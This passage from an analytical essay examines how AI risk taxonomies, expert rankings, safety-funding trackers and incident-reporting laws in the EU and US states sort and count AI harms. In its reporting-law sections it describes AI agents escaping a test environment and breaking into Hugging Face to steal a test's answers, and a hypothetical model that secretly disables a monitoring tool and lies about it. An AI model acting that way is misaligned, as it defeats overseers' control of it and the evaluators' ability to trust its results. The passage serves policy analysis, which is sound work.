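The scale also favours broad categories, because the experts judged all the harm a risk could do in five years. If AI fraud costs $120 billion over that period, it passes the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion. If it is split into two categories that cost $60 billion each, neither passes. (A $60 billion loss fits no level, since "severe" ends at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues left this gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test.) One expert similarly calculated that a million software engineers each losing a year's salary of $100,000 would add up to a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were better off.

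The scale fits some risks poorly. It has ten areas of harm, including death, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none for harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

### Where the 24 risks overlap

Saeri and colleagues say they chose the MIT taxonomy because its categories were designed to be mutually exclusive and experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. But in a footnote to the results, they say that the weapons and cyberattacks category overlaps with dangerous capabilities in practice. The first covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and the second covers harm from the capabilities themselves, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both.

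The footnote is more convincing, and it makes the top of the ranking harder to interpret. An expert who fears AI-assisted biological weapons has good reason to rate both risks highly. One scenario could then help put both in the top five, and merging them would open a place for another risk.

The experts' comments show that other category boundaries were unclear to them too. The false information category is meant for inadvertent falsehoods, but one expert justified a high severity rating for it by citing the cost of scams, which have their own category. Another cited propaganda that keeps governments in power, which belongs under disinformation. These are selected comments, so they can't show how often experts counted harms from other categories. But if many did, false information may rank in the top five partly because of those harms.

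The list also mixes causes with consequences. Competitive dynamics does little harm on its own, but it can lead companies to release unsafe systems, and one expert raised several ratings after deciding that some of the worst scenarios begin with it. Another expert gave lack of transparency a low rating because its consequences already appear under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable. But different experts rated different risks, and a cause will rank near the top or the bottom depending on whether most of its raters count its consequences.

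The wording of a category's definition might also affect expert judgment. The definition of dangerous capabilities names eight examples, from deception to self-proliferation, while the definition of governance failure names no specific disaster. According to support theory, a longer list of examples might bring more evidence to mind. However, Fischhoff and colleagues found that extra detail within a branch had little effect, so the wording probably matters less than whether a risk appears as one item or two.

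### Merging two of the experts' top concerns

The study also asked the experts which of the 24 risks concerned them most. They could choose up to three, including risks outside their own field.

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

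Competitive dynamics and false information rank in the top five by severity but are not among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI ranks 8th among the concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't capture. The form of the question could also contribute, because experts can rate every risk as severe but can name only three top concerns.

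The categories "disinformation" and "loss of consensus reality" would be easy to merge. The first covers the use of AI for propaganda, censorship and surveillance, and the second covers personalised falsehoods that leave people without a shared view of the facts. One expert explained a rating for loss of consensus reality by describing governments using AI-made media to spread distrust, which fits disinformation at least as well.

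Experts could choose both disinformation and loss of consensus reality, so a category merging the two would have between 22.1 percent, if nearly everyone who chose one also chose the other, and 43.7 percent, if nobody chose both. It would overtake weapons and cyberattacks if fewer than 16.9 percent of the experts chose both. The percentages appear to come from 213 answers, which would mean 57 votes for weapons and cyberattacks, 47 for disinformation and 46 for loss of consensus reality. On those counts, the merged category would rank first unless at least 36 of the 46 experts who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

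An overlap that large seems unlikely. If the two choices were unrelated, about 10 experts would have made both, and the merged category would have about 39 percent. Experts worried about disinformation may be more likely to also choose loss of consensus reality, or they may avoid using two votes on similar risks. The study's data are public, so anyone can find the actual figure by counting the experts who chose both.

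Merging only this pair would be unfair, though, because the researchers say weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap. Together, those two would have between 26.8 and 48.4 percent, depending on how many experts chose both. If those choices were also unrelated, the figure would be about 43 percent, and the combined concern, AI-enabled attacks, would still lead. The ranking of single risks can't show whether experts worry more about such attacks or about the loss of reliable information, because it splits each concern between separate entries.

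Even an exact count would not show how the experts would have voted on a shorter list that merged disinformation with loss of consensus reality. Anyone who had chosen both would have had one more vote to use, and might have given it to power centralisation. The merged entry might also have attracted fewer people than its two parts did, as the fault tree experiment suggests.

### Can the Delphi method prevent these effects?

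Saeri and colleagues showed everyone the same definitions, tested the survey on six experts who explained their thinking aloud, and let people correct misunderstandings in later rounds. The experts also rated the severity of each risk separately, so a longer list could not lower a rating by leaving fewer percentage points to share out, as happened with the Stanford doctors' estimate for gastroenteritis.

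But separate ratings have their own problem. Redelmeier and colleagues asked each of 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv to estimate the chance of only one outcome for a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

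Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the estimates should add up to 100 percent. They added up to 164 percent, and each estimate was higher than the rate in the medical literature. The doctors knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, but each still gave too much weight to the one they were asked about.

The AI experts' estimates have no such check. Several AI risks could cause catastrophes in the same five years, and one catastrophe could count under several risks, so a total well above 100 percent would not prove a mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. If rating each risk separately raised every estimate by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. But it could raise estimates most for risks that are easy to picture, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that attacks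 are easier to picture on their scale than gradual social change.

Repeated rounds correct misunderstandings better than they remove the list's influence. An expert who confused disinformation with accidental falsehoods can learn the difference from other people's comments. But everyone sees the same 24 risks in every round, so the group may come to agree on answers that the list has shaped. The expert vote behind OWASP's ranking of security risks is open to the same doubt.

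An experiment could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning half of a group of AI experts to see the present list and the other half to see a list that merges disinformation and loss of consensus reality. Researchers would then compare the share who chose at least one of the two risks on the first list with the share who chose the merged risk on the second. Saeri and colleagues could not make this comparison because all their experts saw the same list. With about 213 participants, the two shares would have to differ by roughly 13 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. An effect as large as the 19 points among the Stanford doctors would probably be detectable, but a smaller one, which could still reorder the top five concerns, would require a larger group.

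## How funding trackers sort grants

Donors who want to know which parts of AI safety lack money can add up past grants instead of asking experts. Whoever adds them up must decide what counts as AI safety, what counts as a grant and which topic each grant belongs to. The totals still look more solid than votes or counts of news stories, because each grant has a definite sum and a named recipient.

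A dataset on the history of AI safety, compiled in mid-2026, shows how much decisions about sorting grants matter. It itemises 79 grants worth a total of $763.6 million. Field-building, which includes fellowships and funds that pass money on to others, is the largest category, at $326.1 million. Evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, account for $96.7 million, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for about $1 million.

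Another $83.6 million has no topic, mostly because the entries cover technical safety work in general. If this money were assigned to topics, field-building would still be the largest, but interpretability's total could come close to that of evaluations.

### What counts as a grant

Open Philanthropy, for years the field's largest donor, has two totals in the dataset, $176.8 million and $304.5 million. The lower figure is the sum of its individual grants. The higher one is the sum of its annual totals up to 2024, which include many grants that the dataset doesn't list separately. Only individual grants have topics, so the ranking of topics leaves out at least $127.7 million of Open Philanthropy's money, which is more than all funders combined gave to evaluations.

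The dataset also lacks most of the later giving by Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charity funding platform, puts the funder's 2025 grants at $409 million, more than the dataset's higher figure for the whole previous decade. That total includes $324.3 million from Coefficient's fund dedicated to AI and $85.0 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which need not involve AI. Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million.

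These grants weaken one of the dataset's main findings, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Governments account for $339 million of the itemised total. About $125 million of that went to the UK's 2023 taskforce on advanced AI. That leaves at most $214 million for 2024 to mid-2026, which is less than Coefficient's AI fund gave in 2025 alone.

Most of the government money is also announced budgets rather than payments. Canada's $36.5 million, for example, covers five years. Without the government entries, the total for all topics would fall to about $425 million, and the total for evaluations from $96.7 million to $20.7 million.

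Private pledges are also an unreliable measure of funding. The FTX Future Fund promised about $160 million in 2022, but it had paid only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. The dataset leaves such pledges out of its totals.

Some large grants are partly pledges. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, as its largest AI safety grant ever. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund could not find the grant in Coefficient's public database, which by November listed 75 grants worth $240.6 million from the AI fund for 2026. Including it would add one grant to the count but raise the total value by 45 percent without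 the conditional part, or 67 percent with it.

The date assigned to a grant can create a trend. In the dataset, governance funding rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. This series appears to leave out the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to found CSET. If that grant were counted in full in 2019, funding would have peaked that year and fallen since. If it were spread over its five-year term, it would add $11 million a year, and funding would have less than tripled between 2019 and 2023.

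Companies also support safety work without making grants. The dataset lists $268.5 million of venture capital for safety startups separately, because investors expect a return. Manifund's main table excludes Nvidia's promise of computing power, valued at $250 million over five years. An overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, estimated that four companies' safety teams cost about $32 million a year. It multiplied estimated staff numbers by typical salaries, then doubled the result for overheads. The estimate assumed that OpenAI had only 5 to 20 safety staff, so it is a poor guide to current spending.

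### Where the UK money belongs

Field-building's total grew when the dataset's compiler added large government programmes, including the UK taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Moving a grant from one topic to another lowers the first total and raises the second, so it closes the gap by twice the size of the grant. If F is the total for field-building and E the total for evaluations, the amount x needed to reverse their order is:

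x > (F − E) / 2 = (326.1 − 96.7) / 2 = 114.7

Moving more than $114.7 million from field-building to evaluations would therefore put evaluations first. Moving the taskforce's £100 million ($125 million at the dataset's exchange rate) would be enough, leaving field-building with $201.1 million and evaluations with $221.7 million.

There is a good argument for classifying the UK institute's whole budget as evaluations, since Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* lists evaluations first among the institute's activities. But it also lists fundamental research and the organisation of summits. If these took even a tenth of the £100 million (about $125 million), the remaining $112.5 million would be too little to make evaluations the largest category.

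The stronger reason to question the ranking is that the dataset puts similar institutions in different categories. It counts $76 million for the Canadian, Australian and US safety institutes and the EU's AI Office under evaluations, but it counts the UK taskforce under field-building. Putting all five in either category would be consistent, but the choice would determine the ranking. Evaluations would rank first if it included all five, but would have only $20.7 million, against $402.1 million for field-building, if they were all moved there.

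The dataset's $159 million figure for the UK institute (UK AISI) also includes the Alignment Project, a £27 million programme of research grants. If alignment research has its own category, this money belongs there and in neither of the other two. Not all of the money comes from the UK government. UK AISI lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the project's backers. A tracker that credits the full amount to Britain and also counts the backers' contributions will count some of the money twice.

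### Did interpretability receive only $1 million?

The dataset lists $1.04 million in itemised grants for interpretability, which is clearly too low. Open Philanthropy alone gave the research group EleutherAI $2.6 million over four years for this work, and Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) records another $1.1 million. Each of these grants is larger than the dataset's total for the topic.

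Smaller grants add to the difference, including a gift to Stanford listed by Good Ventures (a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy) and the grant described in Giving What We Can's *AI Interpretability Research at Harvard University*.

| Recipient | Amount | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | $2,642,273 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, 2024 | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
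| Stanford University | $743,500 | Good Ventures |
| Northeastern University, 2022 | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| Northeastern University, postdoctoral position | $116,072 | Open Philanthropy |
| Harvard University | $110,000 | Giving What We Can |
| FAR.AI, more interpretable model design | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Neel Nanda, independent researcher | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| FAR.AI, general interpretability research | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |
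| Total | $5,488,990 | |

These nine grants total more than five times the dataset's figure, and the list is probably incomplete. They average about $0.6 million, while the dataset's 79 entries average nearly $10 million. A dataset with so few entries will miss many small grants, which matters most for topics that depend on them.

Grants that cover several topics could raise the total further. Open Philanthropy gave Harvard $1 million for work on interpretability, controllability and safety together. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* describes a $737,000 grant for research, course materials and mentoring, so part of it could count as field-building. Open Philanthropy also gave $1.56 million for operating expenses to Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a mathematical approach, to study how training data and design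 affect models. The dataset counts papers on this theory as interpretability, so a consistent comparison would count the grant the same way.

The hardest case is a single entry of $15.7 million for 23 researchers. Open Philanthropy lists five of them under interpretability but doesn't say how much each received. If all 23 received equal shares, those five would account for $3.4 million. Adding that estimate to the mixed grants and the nine grants in the table brings the total to about $12.2 million.

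The correction shrinks one of the dataset's most striking results. Its compiler calculated that interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict at the field's average number of papers per dollar. With $5.5 million in funding, the ratio falls to about 7, and with $12.2 million, to about 3. These lower ratios assume that the average stays the same, but a thorough search would probably find missing grants for other topics too.

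Interpretability still appears to produce more papers per grant dollar than average. But much of the best-known research comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which pay for it themselves. Investors also put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Counting this investment would raise the topic's total to about $62 million, well above the total for evaluations if government budgets are left out.

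### When an organisation works on several topics

Many grants support an organisation rather than a project. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), a typical announcement, says the money will expand both research and field-building. A tracker could put all the money under one topic, divide it according to the organisation's spending, or create a category for general support. Putting it all under field-building would make research look less well funded than it is.

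An organisation's past work can be a poor guide to what a new grant pays for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. A tracker that gave it one permanent label would put either its older or its newer grants in the wrong category.

An analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants handles this uncertainty better. The fund, financed by the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million that year. The analyst looked at the recent work of 89 recipients and assigned each to one or two cause areas. The minimum for an area counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly or entirely in it. The maximum adds the full grants of organisations that might have received money for other work. The estimate is the midpoint between the two.

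| Cause area | Estimate | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2 million | $30.6 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3 million | $2.9 million |
| Various | $2.1 million | $1.3 million | $2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | $0.03 million | $0.3 million |

AI would rank first however the analyst divided the mixed grants, because its minimum is nearly ten times the maximum for biosecurity. The division could change which category ranks second, since the ranges for biosecurity and "various" overlap. The history dataset and Manifund's table both use the fund's overall total of about $35 million for 2025, so they include roughly $4 million to $7 million that went to other causes.

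Manifund mostly uses AI to assign cause areas in *Trace*, a much larger database, and warns that the labels may be inaccurate. By November 2026 the database covered $3.5 billion in AI safety funding and more than 4,900 grants. It should miss fewer small grants than a list of 79, but it also includes rough estimates for funders that don't report their giving. For one of these, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, only 9 percent of the recorded $47 million is itemised, so nobody can sort most of that money by topic.

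Trackers also have to decide how to count money that passes through several organisations. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot has since made more than $9 million in grants. Adding both sums could count the same dollars twice, but leaving out BlueDot's grants would hide whether the money ultimately paid for courses, career changes or research. A tracker can avoid both problems by using the original donors' grants for the overall total and the final recipients for the breakdown by topic.

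Even totals for past years keep changing. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed 184 grants from Coefficient's AI fund for 2025, and the November edition lists 189. The 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants. Anyone comparing two years should use data downloaded on the same day and allow for grants from the later year that the funder has not yet published.

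### AI safety and responsible AI

The January 2025 overview counts only work on risks from advanced AI, especially threats to human survival. By design, it excludes effects on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. These subjects make up much of the MIT taxonomy, but a reader can't use the overview to judge whether they are underfunded.

A wider definition that included Humanity AI, an initiative of ten philanthropies with a reported commitment of $500 million, would raise the history dataset's total from $763.6 million to about $1.26 billion. As a single category, "responsible AI" would rank first, well ahead of field-building's $326.1 million. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) lists education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture as its three central areas. If, for illustration, the money were split equally among them, each would rank below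 field-building but above evaluations.

However, this comparison mixes a commitment with itemised grants, and counting FTX's original pledge would have done the same. Adding the $10 million open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced in September would barely change the total. A fair comparison would either wait for the grants or include every funder's commitments.

OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 named nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. With a first fund of the same size in 2025, the total is $100 million, slightly more than the history dataset records for evaluations. Yet Manifund's table of AI safety funders lists the foundation at $0 for 2025. This is reasonable under a narrow definition of AI safety, since many of the grants help community groups explore AI rather than study its dangers. But a reader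 who took the table to cover all AI-related philanthropy would be badly misled.

Other grants count as AI safety under some sorting methods but not others. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to reduce AI risks. The foundation filed its 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and its 2026 grant under "Just Societies" and "Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Anyone searching the funding areas for AI safety would miss both grants, but a tracker that sorts by stated purpose would probably include them.

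### What the totals can show about neglect

A topic may have a low total because few people fund it, because its funding comes through small grants, general support or company salaries, or because the tracker excludes it. Fraud, for instance, leads the MIT Tracker's incident counts, but a funding tracker limited to risks from advanced AI has little reason to record grants for preventing scams. Readers can't judge from that funding tracker whether banks, police forces or consumer charities are spending enough on fraud prevention.

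Even an accurate funding total can't show how much money a topic needs. A mathematician may need a salary and an office, while a team testing large models may need to spend millions of dollars on computing. Comparing funding with the number of papers doesn't solve this. The history dataset counts preprints, which suits technical research better than governance, where the main result may be a briefing or a change in the law. In that dataset, governance received more money than expected from its number of papers, but this could simply reflect the kind of work governance groups do.

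Some of the missing information may become harder to find. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic is setting up its philanthropic fund as a company it wholly owns. Unlike a foundation, the fund won't have to file public tax returns, which *Trace* uses as one of its sources. If Anthropic publishes few details, a topic the fund supports generously could look neglected.

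Funding data are still worth using because people can check them more easily than most incident counts. A few funders' public records were enough to reveal the error in the interpretability total, without estimating how many events journalists had missed. Large differences can also remain after reasonable changes to how grants are sorted, as AI's lead over biosecurity at the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. And donors have to decide where to give even when the records are incomplete. If they ignore the data, they may default to organisations they happen to know or, as the experiments on budgets suggest, spread their money too evenly across whatever topics they see listed.

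A tracker is most useful for finding topics to investigate. A donor who sees only $1 million listed for interpretability can look up the recipients, search for grants missing from the tracker and ask researchers what they would do with more money. The donor might learn that university groups are short of grants even though companies are spending heavily on the same subject, which a single total for interpretability would not show.

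## How laws and policy reports use the categories

Governments could use category totals to look for problems that deserve more attention, much as donors use funding totals. They also write categories into law, and a company's lawyers must then decide whether an event falls into one of them. A badly placed boundary may mislead readers of a chart, and in a reporting law it can keep an event from being recorded at all.

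### Citations and decisions

The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* have both used the MIT Tracker, and *Time* highlighted the growth of the Malicious Actors domain. These citations show that the Tracker's results reach a wide audience, but they don't show that any government or aid agency changed a decision because of them.

Agarwal and Nene, who work at institutions under India's communications and defence ministries, quote the totals for AIAAIC and AIID only to show the size of each database. They argue that the two databases are too different to combine, and this argument does not depend on any category. They report no decision based on the totals. More than 30 countries and international organisations back the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Mengesha and colleagues cite to support the caveat that monitoring relies on raw counts from the news, without standard definitions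 or any adjustment for exposure.

Policy reports can also argue from particular events. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on how to carry out its law on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. To show that the risks have become real, its summary cites models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases, and gives no incident count.

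The clearest link between AI incidents and official action comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July 2026. AI agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the site to steal the test's answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that were not yet public.

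California legislators held a hearing on the attack in August. Later that month, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, the frontier AI law the company had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

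These are questions and requests rather than new rules, but they are better evidence of influence than a citation. A ranking did not prompt them either. In AIID, the break-in would normally count as one incident, the same as a lost-dog scam.

### What companies must report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

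The EU's AI Act uses the term *serious incident*. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues give it as 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. These deadlines apply to providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the period starts when a provider knows of a possible serious incident and has found a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The first report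 may be incomplete.

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for the most powerful ones, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office under a separate article. That article requires them to report "without undue delay", according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

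The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. After amendments in 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. So providers of high-risk systems will probably file few reports before those dates.

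SB 53 uses the term *critical safety incident*, which covers four situations:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

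The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final text adopts California's definition, which Illinois also uses.

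### Three cases and a real one

The table applies these definitions to three invented events and the Hugging Face break-in. The last column shows whether each event would meet AIID's entry rules.

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in the three US states? | AIID incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital system's error kills a patient | Yes, if the system is high-risk | No | Yes |
| Criminals steal $200 million with a deepfake | Probably not | No | Yes |
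| A model deceives its developer, but nobody is harmed | No | Possibly | Possibly, as a near harm |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

In the first case, a hospital's AI system ranks emergency patients by urgency and puts a man with a heart attack near the end of the queue, and he dies waiting. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so once the high-risk rules apply, the provider would have 10 days to report the death. If the system is legally a medical device, however, the 2024 text requires reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, and the EU's existing device-safety rules cover the death. Under the state laws, one death from a wrong ranking is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control, even if the hospital's system runs on a frontier model.

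In the second case, a gang imitates a company's directors on a video call and persuades an employee to transfer money. The gang will not report the fraud, and the EU does not usually treat a video generator as high-risk. If the tool runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer might have to report the fraud, provided it finds out and the loss counts as "serious harm to property". According to Taylor Wessing, the factors in the Commission's draft guidance include how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. Stolen money could meet both tests, though a lawyer might argue that nothing was damaged. The fraud does not reach the reporting thresholds in the US state laws, because the loss is far below $1 billion and nobody was injured.

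In the third case, a model doing routine programming for its developer secretly switches off a monitoring tool and lies about it. Engineers notice before any harm occurs. The EU's definition requires actual harm, so this event would not qualify. The event might fit the fourth situation in the state laws, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard that condition is to apply, and Arnold and Llerena examine the case against each part of it. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide this. The test was supposed to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. The requirement of a higher catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was injured.

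A California emergency services official told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Pho (2026) covered the dispute for the San Francisco news site Mission Local in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* and reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be.

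Harmless deception may therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU, while a break-in seems to be reportable in the EU but not in California. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or a higher risk until someone investigates, and that a report is supposed to provide that information. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety failures, even when no harm occurred. This would produce many more reports, but they argue the burden would be low because the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

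### What official statistics would show

Before a news-based database can pick up a harm, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI played a part, record it and tell others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a fatal self-driving crash in the United States to reach the databases easily. They contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

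A reporting duty could reveal such cases. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so a provider that learned its model was breaking anti-discrimination law would have to report it. Discrimination might then make up a larger share of EU reports than of news-based records. Reporting would still depend on the provider noticing the pattern and admitting that it was unlawful.

Fraud has the most incidents in the MIT Tracker, but it would almost disappear from reports made under the duty on high-risk systems. Only about a quarter of the Tracker's incidents involve such systems. Most of the rest would fall outside the duty however serious the harm, although some might be reportable as incidents involving general-purpose models.

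The state laws could put yet another category first. They apply to only a handful of companies, so a year's total might be two or three reports, and one more could change the order. If two reports concerned deceptive models, deception would be the leading category in California, even though it hardly appears in databases built from the news.

US crash records show how much a reporting duty can affect a ranking. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, mostly involving property damage. The 2025 figure alone is about three times the 329 fraud incidents in the MIT Tracker's earlier snapshot. If AIID gave each of these crashes its own incident number, self-driving vehicles would probably become the largest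 category of AI harm. (The true number of crashes is somewhat lower, because several companies may report the same one.)

Reported incidents involving self-driving cars fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, based on rough estimates by Mengesha and colleagues that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The increase in total reports therefore doesn't show that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

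Reporting deadlines could distort official totals too. Suppose two infrastructure failures, two deaths and two cases of serious property damage happen every day for a 30-day month, and companies report each on the last permitted day. By the end of the month, authorities would have 56 reports of infrastructure failures, 40 of deaths and 30 of property damage. Infrastructure failures would appear to be the most common, although all three happened equally often. The remaining reports would arrive over the next two weeks, so an agency could avoid the error by waiting to publish.

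Agencies might not publish totals. EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them or make them public. California's emergency services office reports to the Legislature and the governor, but it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack. If there are few incidents, leaving out the sensitive ones could remove a whole category from the report.

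### What practitioners want

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video and the rest in writing. They also collected 44 questionnaires, 29 of them from people they had already consulted. On a five-point scale, 41 of the 44 chose one of the top two answers when asked how much the field needs better estimates of the severity of different types of incident, and 40 did so for estimates of change over time.

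These figures probably overstate demand, because the researchers asked about the aims of their own project and people who agree to discuss incident monitoring are likely to care about it already. Still, interviewees described relying on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, which are poor ways to tell whether a type of incident is becoming more common.

Mengesha and colleagues write that survey respondents had most difficulty knowing which risks were increasing. But their table defines 1 as "very hard" and 5 as "very easy", and 23 of the 44 respondents chose 4 or 5, while 13 chose 1 or 2. The labels are probably reversed. If they are correct, most respondents found the task easy.

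Interviewees wanted the data for different purposes. People in financial services wanted trends for their own sector, to justify security reviews and help price insurance. People in healthcare wanted evidence on the size of possible harms, to use in submissions to regulators. Government staff said that even a minimum estimate of how common an incident is would help with risk assessments. An EU policy adviser wanted a central record of changing risks to support updates to the AI Act's code of practice. Some technical safety testers saw little practical use for incident trends, because they set priorities by what new models can do.

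Campaigners said that evidence of growing harm would make their case more persuasive. Their need for this evidence is legitimate, but it also gives them a reason to choose whichever grouping shows the steepest rise. Published definitions of each category would make such a choice easier to spot.

Forty-two of the 44 respondents said they would use results from a dashboard if they could trust them. To trust them, they wanted clear rules for including incidents, repeatable methods, open acknowledgement of gaps and consistency over time. Apart from the project's own aims, respondents most often asked for more incident data that people could filter and sort themselves.

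### One set of categories or several

The OECD wants incident records to be comparable across countries. Its 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria and uses the OECD's own definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare the framework with the Commission's draft template and a proposal from CSET.

In the hospital case, the provider would enter the product's registration number and software version, what went wrong and the likely cause on the Commission's form. It might write that staff had trusted the ranking too much. The OECD's form has separate categories for overreliance, human error and intentional misuse, so an analyst could count overreliance cases without reading every description. It also has fields for whether the system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and which groups it affected. CSET's form would add other fields, such as whether the harm can be remedied.

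The best argument for a common form is that databases are nearly impossible to compare without one. Agarwal and Nene checked AIID and AIAAIC against a list of 26 public fields that they think every incident database should have. Only five were in both: the incident's number, title and date, and the system's developer and deployer. None of these describes a harm or a cause. They did not count the taxonomies that AIID hosts, which describe harms and causes but cover only some incidents. If the two databases had different leading categories, a reader could not easily tell whether the difference came from the events or the forms.

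Common records would be especially useful for rare failures. If the same hospital AI system contributed to one death in each of six countries, each regulator might treat its case as an isolated mistake. If all six records named the product and version in the same way, the regulators would be able to see the pattern.

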